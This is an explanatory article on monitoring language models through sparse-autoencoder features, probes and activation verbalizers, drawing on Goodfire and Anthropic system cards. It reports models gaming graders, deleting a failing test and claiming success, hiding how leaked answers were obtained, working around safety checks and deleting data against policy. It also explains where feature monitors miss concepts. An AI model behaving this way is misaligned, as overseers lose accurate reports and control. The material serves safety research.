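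The choice of classifier may also matter. Goodfire's ordinary raw-activation probes used decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. Goodfire tried logistic regression and found that trees worked better, but the method that works best on synthetic messages may not work best on real ones. The attention probes, which can combine many numbers at once, held up better on real messages than the tree-based probes.

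The comparison with DeBERTa is less favorable to the SAE, because DeBERTa did at least as well and is a considerably smaller model. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases. It argues for probes because a company already running the second model can add one for a new kind of data at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones. It also says the SAE probe's features are very interpretable, but it has not published results on this.

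The large savings are relative to language models that read every message. The research post reports that the probe cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, both of which performed comparably to the probe. A promotional page, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives a range of 15 to 500 times. The saving does not depend on the SAE, because a raw-activation probe on the same small model would be just as cheap. Rakuten's saving is much smaller than the 10,000-fold saving at Google because Rakuten has to run an extra model to get the activations.

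The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. The gap shows that the model's activations contain far more information than its answers reveal. It is not evidence for SAEs in particular, because only the probe had learned from labelled examples.

Rakuten deployed the SAE probes on its agent platform. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Neither of Goodfire's accounts includes error rates from after the launch. The 44 million in the promotional title is the number of people who use Rakuten's services in Japan each month, not the number whose messages the monitor checks.

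Goodfire's staff have also acknowledged that SAEs are not always the better choice. The notes to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 interview with two employees, say that SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Rakuten's monitor looks for the last of these.

### Other monitors in use

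Rakuten's monitor seems to be the only one in a live product that a company has publicly described as using SAE features. Anthropic has used features to monitor training runs, but that happens before users are involved. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026), two Goodfire researchers describe a shift in the company's research from SAEs to the geometric structure of activations, and an early method for reducing hallucinations that uses probes during training.

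## How have AI developers used features before releasing a model?

Anthropic monitors training runs as part of a wider effort to examine its models' internals before release. It describes this work in system cards, its reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, presents what the company believes was the first such examination of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

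The motive was that a model may behave better in an ordinary safety test than in real use if it recognises the test. A typical test puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email, gives it a chance to delete incriminating files, and records whether it does. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic had noticed that models seldom do anything harmful after saying so. Testers can set aside replies with such remarks, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then the only evidence would be in its activations.

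### What changed during Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions, so the team could use it to compare them. They ran an early version and the final model on eight sets of text and ranked the features by how much their activation rose between the two, as in the GPT-4o study.

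Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. On all four, features for fake or artificial content were among the ten whose activation rose most. One such feature, labelled "fake or suspicious content", is active on false statements and invented terms. It ranked first on two sets, third on another and fifth on the last. For one set, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise there could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests. The features' activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

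Picking out these features took judgement, because the same top-ten lists also include features for word fragments, C# code and the colons that follow field names in data files. An automated system wrote most of the labels, but staff wrote their own for the features that interested them. On random chat questions, some features changed a great deal, but most of those represented conversation formatting.

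Other features became less active, including one that represents harmful AI characters with a mystical way of speaking and one that is active on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this decline as a sign that the model's behaviour had really improved. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, though the company says this does not rule deception out.

A second method, which needs no SAE, supported the finding about tests. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method exaggerates the difference between two models' scores:

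amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If the old model scores a token at 2 and the new model scores it at 3, α = 1 gives a score of 4. When the team amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, the resulting model described the scenarios as tests more frequently, and often earlier in its reply.

### Suppressing test awareness

To see whether these features affected behaviour, the team steered Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness with ten SAE features and four contrast directions. A contrast direction is a difference-in-means direction with one example on each side. For instance, the team subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

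| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Misbehaves with test awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the invented scenarios meant to tempt the model, suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model. This comparison is less informative for the contrast directions, because the team did not scale them to that strength.

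In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention being tested. When researchers suppressed a contrast direction, it finished its routine work and deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it did not say so. However, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves, so suppressing the direction may simply have damaged its reasoning.

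In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train another system on customer data marked "do not use", which it normally left out. Across these conversations, the steered model mostly became more willing to comply with harmful instructions, but it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic also used four of the features, without steering, to predict which of 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. The company concludes that test awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even with test awareness suppressed, the final model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

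Another possible explanation is that the suppressed directions contain some ethical caution as well as test awareness. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the features mentions good or bad conduct.

### Explaining odd behaviour in Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic was also using features to explain particular behaviours that other tests had found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a maths problem for which a software tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the team suspected that the model was lying.

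An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a feature for numbers ending in 91, from that earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's result. The deception features became active after the model had written "491". Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive but afterwards registered that its report was misleading. An engineer who saw only that deception features were active in the reply would probably have reached the wrong conclusion.

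The team also looked at when features became active to help investigate some of Opus 4.6's refusals. The model refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, compared with about 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, a user wanted to make safety tests more realistic so that models would not recognise them. Opus 4.6 refused on the grounds that this would undermine the tests. This reason made little sense, so the team wondered whether it was a pretext.

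Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while the model was reading the prompt, which suggests that it had mistaken the request for a harmful one. The team also found no additional active features for concealment or false excuses when the model gave its reasons. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the SAE may not have had a feature for this kind of excuse.

Anthropic also repeated the comparison of features across training. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on the tests of misbehaviour, so the model may have come to associate these scenarios less with fiction. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, as intended. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many tests, which Anthropic does not explain. The company saw nothing particularly concerning in these changes.

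Finally, the team used features to monitor a fraction of the transcripts produced during training. One group of test-awareness features produced true positives in about one transcript in 1,000. In these transcripts, the model was often stuck on an impossible task, such as proving a false theorem or searching an empty database. It usually wrote that it suspected a test, so searching the text would probably have found most of these cases too.

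### The training monitor for Mythos Preview

Anthropic first used this kind of monitoring on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive work, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in April, describes the procedure:

1. Choose the concepts to watch for, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.
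2. Have an automated system build pairs of contrasting examples for each concept, and use them to find the matching features. Add any notable features that staff have come across while studying individual transcripts.
3. Sample transcripts from training at intervals, and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
4. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the 99th percentile compared with a reference set.
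5. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and remove groups in which the feature was active for a dull reason. The model may only have been reading about deception, for example, or writing a story with a deceptive character.
6. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and have staff read the worst ones.

Because the threshold in step 4 is relative, each feature will flag about 1% of the training transcripts if they resemble the reference set, even if the model has done nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore uses the features to choose which transcripts to examine more closely, and the later steps to determine whether there is a problem. It has published examples of what the monitor found but not how many flagged transcripts showed a problem, so the monitor's accuracy is unknown.

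In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer it was working on for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

In another case, the model needed to delete some files as part of a change, but a mistake in the training setup left it without a tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it reasoned about doing this. The solution was valid, so checking only the outcome would have revealed no problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for an action it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere, much as training on bad car advice led GPT-4o to suggest crimes.

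Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found with the monitor, but it never used the features' activations directly as a training signal. Doing so could have made the monitor unreliable. A model rewarded for keeping a deception feature inactive might become more honest, or it might learn to deceive without activating the feature, and the monitor's readings would look the same in either case.

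### A feature for unsafe code that led to refusals

An active feature also does not reliably show what a model intends. An early version of Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but it lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed to do so before. The model then searched for credentials in places where it should not have looked. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive method.

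To test whether this feature was causing the search, the team replayed the episode many times while steering with it. Subtracting the feature made the search less common, as expected, and the model did the task by ordinary means. But adding the feature also made the search less common, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

In some other situations, adding a moderate amount of a similar feature increased the misbehaviour, while adding more led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. At low strength, the feature may mainly make the model consider the action, but at high strength the representation of wrongness dominates and the model refuses.

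As support, the company compared the feature with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar were all unpleasant and intense, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity for those three was only 0.13, where 1 means two directions are identical, so the resemblance is slight.

The same feature could therefore be active both when a model is about to do something dangerous and when it is about to refuse. A monitor can use the feature to find situations involving danger, but someone has to read the transcript to learn what the model did. Permanently suppressing the feature to make the model safer might instead weaken the model's ability to recognise danger and refuse.

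A second episode shows that a feature can describe an action correctly without revealing the model's attitude to it. An automated safety check stopped the model from putting a risky setting into a program. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these. Yet written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic thinks both readings are right, because the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check without showing that it thought this was wrong. The safety check caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote an acceptable version.

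Features were more useful for judging whether a mistake was innocent. In a third case, the model was not supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the mistake was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

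The model then submitted the leaked figure without saying how it had obtained it, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at this point, but they added little evidence because the model had already written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

### Where the SAEs fell short

The clearest gap in the SAE concerned grader awareness, which is reasoning about who or what will score the model's work. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

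Anthropic examined the episode with the SAE and with an activation verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens. One description referred to a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", though the model wrote nothing about grading. The active SAE features included one for knowingly breaking rules and others for illegal or harmful actions, but none for grader awareness.

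Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions mentioned grading so often. The company suspects the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for the concept. This is plausible, since the SAE in the auditing game also had features for individual habits but none for the motive behind them.

However, the verbalizer could be partly wrong. Verbalizers sometimes invent details, and a grader would be an easy guess here because the model's instructions said that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. Anthropic also did not test whether any reasoning about a grader affected the model's decision to delete the file.

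The team also had trouble explaining how post-training had changed the model. They took transcripts of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but was slightly less likely to deceive or act destructively.

They could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activity did not have a fixed meaning. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how strongly it affected behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues had found in misaligned models. In some cases, a plain text search worked better. The team searched the training data for key phrases and commands from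 the bad behaviour and found examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

### Findings that came from other tools

Many of the best-known results in these system cards did not come from SAEs. In the table, the Opus 4.6 results that mention a verbalizer come from an early version of that tool, which Anthropic then called an activation oracle.

| Finding | Model | Tool |
|---|---|---|
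| The model inferred a user's native language long before switching to it | Opus 4.6 | Verbalizer, with an SAE feature as support in one of five cases |
| Suppressing test awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Contrast directions |
| Test awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, and was mostly unspoken | Mythos Preview | Verbalizer, plus a check of the text |
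| Calm emotions made destructive actions more likely | Mythos Preview | Emotion directions |

The experiments on test awareness show the change most clearly. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed both SAE features and contrast directions, but for the two later models it used only contrast directions. In Opus 4.6, suppressing one of the four directions noticeably increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful users and instructions.

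Anthropic gives two interpretations of this result. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, treating a conversation as a possible test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case doing so would also help prevent misuse in real conversations.

The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview excludes scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found signs of test awareness in only seven. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer reports test awareness indiscriminately, although ordinary coding is also less dramatic than an invented crisis. A probe based on contrasting prompts was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

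The result on emotions came from a study of destructive actions by the model, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The team found a direction for each emotion by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel it. They then steered the model with many emotion directions, personality directions and SAE features. The three groups that had reliable effects consisted of emotion and personality directions, with no SAE features.

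Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotions push the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones make it deliberate first.

### Later models and other developers

Anthropic gave more attention to grader awareness in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Grader awareness increased during training and was less common in deployment settings. Steering against it changed how the model communicated during coding tasks. Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning about being graded was significant and did not always appear in its text.

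By July, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) were doing the work that SAEs had done for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an AI investigator that reads an NLA's descriptions of a transcript and looks for places where they conflict with what the model wrote. The card's section on the model's internals does not mention SAEs.

The order of the work also changed. For Mythos Preview, SAE features had identified the transcripts to examine. For Opus 5, monitors of the model's behaviour first flagged worrying transcripts, and the investigator then used the NLA to look for reasoning that the text did not show. This is a less ambitious use of a model's internals, because it depends on the behaviour already looking suspicious. It is also more practical, because an NLA needs a lot of computation for each token.

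The most common finding was again reasoning about a grader. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and point out the overlap, but its final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient". Nothing in the prompt mentioned grading, so the verbalizer could not have copied the idea from the prompt, as it might have in the case of the deleted test.

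In another case, a policy stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. It considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. The NLA's descriptions from just before it acted indicated that the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not. If the descriptions are accurate, the model was mistaken about its permission, which would need a different remedy than knowingly defying the rule. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, so the released model may behave differently.

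Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internals as a check on its behavioural tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes such an analysis in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is.

OpenAI studied persona features in deliberately misaligned models, which tested the method more than a product. Google DeepMind monitors Gemini with ordinary probes. It has also released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools that lets outside researchers examine its open Gemma 3 models.

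## Are the features stable, complete and correctly labelled?

Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview seems to have had no feature for grader awareness, so the team could not have learned about grader awareness from the active features alone. How much such a gap matters depends on how the features are used. An engineer diagnosing a known fault can test a suspicious feature by ablating it. Someone removing a bias has to trust the labels, at least until they have data to check the result. A developer who cites an inactive deception feature as evidence of honesty needs that feature to exist, to respond to every kind of deception and to be correctly labelled.

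### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs often divide one concept among several features, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a test that uses a probe to detect a concept from the single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. If the second feature makes the probe much more accurate, each of the two covers only part of the concept. In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, this happened for words beginning with "L" but not "N". An engineer who ablated only the best "L" feature would leave part of the concept in place.

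Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an SAE with one feature for words that start with "L" and another for the word "lion". The first feature may not activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty encourages specific features to absorb general ones. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" as a direction p and "lion" as a direction c, both of length one and at right angles, so that the activation on "lion" is p + c. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the direction of the "lion" feature shifts to (p + c)/√2, that feature can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction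 is perfect either way, so training favours the version with the smaller penalty, in which the "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion". The activation still contains p, and later layers can still use it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a measured example. They trained SAEs of several sizes on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, for uses such as search. In each SAE they looked for the feature that best matched words beginning with "a", and recorded how often it was active on particular groups of those words:

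| Features in the SAE | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases. Using its "a" feature to find words beginning with "a" would miss three quarters of the "ab" words. If the same thing happened to a deception feature, a narrower feature might take over cases of invented excuses, and a monitor that read only the general feature would miss them.

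Changes to training can reduce absorption. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. With 20 active features per token, this raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma 2 2B. With 80 or 160 active features, the Gemma score got slightly worse.

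*A is for Absorption* also found more absorption in sparser SAEs. Letting more features be active at once might therefore reduce absorption, but it makes rare features less dependable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2 SAEs, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time on average when 32 features could be active per token, and 49.7% of the time when 128 could. Dictionary size made little difference.

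The cause is the TopK rule. Rare features are often only just strong enough to be included, so a small change in wording lets a competitor push them out. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the ranking steadier between a text and its paraphrase, which raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points. (Some rare features respond to a particular wording, so they *should* switch off when it changes.)

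Absorption and this kind of dropout harm assurance most, because assurance often relies on evidence that a feature was inactive. They affect diagnosis less, because it usually starts from features that were active during the fault.

### Different training runs find different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the matched features were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

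The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, where each had 32,768, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,072. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss meaningful features that another run would find. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

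Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature had a match in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, and were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

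The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to have captured the same information but divided it differently, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same positions on a plane.

The higher figure may partly reflect the smaller dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share fewer features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says frequent and clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. It recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

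Seed dependence does not invalidate a diagnosis that ablation has confirmed, because a direction has the same effect on the model whichever run found it. It is a bigger problem for assurance, because an auditor who finds no feature for concealment in one SAE might find one in another trained on the same model with a different seed. It is only slightly reassuring that unstable features matter little on average, because a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would also hardly affect predictions on ordinary text.

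Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE. This selection makes individual features more trustworthy but probably makes the dictionary less complete, since the least reproducible features tend to be rare.

### Comparisons with random features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained SAE clearly beats one that is partly random, as it should if training uncovers real structure in a model.

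The first test used artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions, and some directions occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are right. All four found mainly the most common directions. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a close relative called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

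The team then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, including three versions with restricted training. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with its encoder. In the third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and when a probe had to detect a concept from a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72). They scored slightly higher on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 versus 0.72).

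The closest matches came mostly from the third version, which is only partly random. A direction held to a cosine of 0.8 can still turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is much closer than a random direction would typically be. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Probing accuracy did not show the same drop, and in one comparison it was 0.70 for both the random and the trained version. Among 73,728 features, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs.

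In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and had a language model label the features. The labels often predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for trained models, especially for larger models. The prediction scores fell to near chance only when the same word was given a new random representation each time it appeared.

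A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, which is enough to produce features that a label can describe. But these features were simpler than those in trained models. They responded to only one word or a few, even in later layers, where trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. A good label score therefore shows that the label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it.

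Of the three uses, diagnosis suffers most from unstable, incomplete or mislabelled features, because a feature with a sensible label and one successful edit can look like the cause of a fault when it isn't. Bias removal suffers less, since an edit that makes the output fairer is useful whatever the feature represents. In both cases it helps to repeat the experiment with random features, as An and colleagues did with CLIP.

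### Benchmark scores

Engineers also have to choose an SAE, and the standard scores are a poor guide. Chanin tested six measures from SAEBench, including SCR and TPP, the two debiasing scores based on SHIFT.

One test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and TPP with 50 features ablated typically varied by 23% of its average. Another test tracked the scores while SAEs were training. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse.

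The third test used artificial activations with known features, so Chanin could include a perfect SAE. With ten features ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with ten features ablated were essentially unrelated to how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin advises against both scores because of these failures.

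This problem matters most for bias removal, because people would use these scores to choose an SAE for that purpose. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that masking raised one SCR score from 8.4 to 20.2, but given Chanin's audit, that increase is hardly evidence that their SAE would remove bias better. The original SHIFT experiment on biographies is unaffected because it measured accuracy directly on balanced data.

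The most reliable measure was the probing test on 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, which varied by only 0.2% between repeats, but even this test did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, each trained from three different seeds, the best-scoring variant on several other measures changed with every seed. Many published improvements in SAE design may be too small for these measures to detect.

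### Testing labels with counterexamples

*DECODE* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in automatic labelling. Sometimes the problem comes from the SAE and no label can fix it, because the feature responds to unrelated text or because two features divide a concept with no clear boundary. In other cases, the labelling model misses something that the activating passages share, such as a word ending, a topic or a tone, and a better attempt could succeed. Different labelling models often give the same feature contradictory labels, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

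The usual scoring method overrates vague labels. Suppose a feature labelled "programming" is active only on text about Dart, a programming language. A judge sees 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not, and must use the label to sort them. If only one of the random texts is about programming, the judge gets 99 out of 100 right. If all 50 inactive texts are instead about other programming languages, the judge gets 50 right, which is no better than guessing.

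*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses counterexamples of this kind, choosing texts on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. A label can also be tested by writing text that fits it and checking whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. One label described web development instructions, but text written to fit it produced no activation because the feature responded to Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

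Bad labels are common enough to distort other research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) graded a model's descriptions of features against automatic labels. In an analysis of the descriptions marked wrong, the error was in the label in 43.5% of cases and in the model's description in about 27%. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes several explanations for each feature, tests them on the SAE and revises them, which should catch some of these errors.

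Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not reveal what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights, rather than the text that activates a feature, to calculate which words each feature promotes. They called a feature semantic if those words were similar in spelling and meaning and the effect was concentrated on a few of them. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed this test. The exact share depends on thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails may still be useful, for example by directing the model's attention. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating a feature that passed affected the predicted word more than ablating a comparable feature that failed.

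Labelling errors are most harmful in bias removal, because someone using SHIFT usually has no balanced data that would expose a mistake. During diagnosis, a wrong label more often just wastes time, because the engineer then steers with the feature and sees the effect.

### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues offer the best defence of SAEs against the claim that their features are unstable. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from one long, fixed list. They prove that if these features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. For example, a dictionary could save space by merging "tree" and "pavement" into a single entry, but describing a tree on its own would then take two entries, one of them to cancel the pavement.

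They also prove that, under further assumptions, SAEs should learn the most common atomic features first, and larger SAEs should add rarer ones. If so, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on Gemini Embedding 2 and on Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

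About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend much more on the data, had a median overlap of 1%.

The theory also explains why the "a" feature nearly vanished in the middle-sized SAE and returned in the largest. A small SAE has room for only one feature for the whole family of words. A medium one does better with combined features such as "a plus ab", and a large one can hold both the general feature and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, so much of the splitting may come from setting the limit on active features too low. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that raising the limit could make rare features less dependable, though they tested a different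 kind of model.

Both are embedding models, whereas most safety research uses the activations that a chatbot computes for each token. Peng and colleagues say testing the theory on those activations is a natural next step. Until someone does, their results don't overturn the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama.

Even if the theory holds for chatbots, it is more helpful for diagnosing problems than for showing that a model is safe. It implies that an SAE of any practical size will leave out the rarest concepts, and in the experiments more common features were more likely to persist. A developer checking for signs of a rare and dangerous behaviour would therefore be relying on the least reliable part of the dictionary.

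### The case for neurons

A more basic challenge is that SAEs may solve a problem that hardly exists. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence and works at Goodfire, which built Rakuten's SAE monitor.

Much of it came from the image classifier Inception v1, including the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that the network seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons, which they interpreted as storing the feature for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The last layer of Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons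 easy to interpret.

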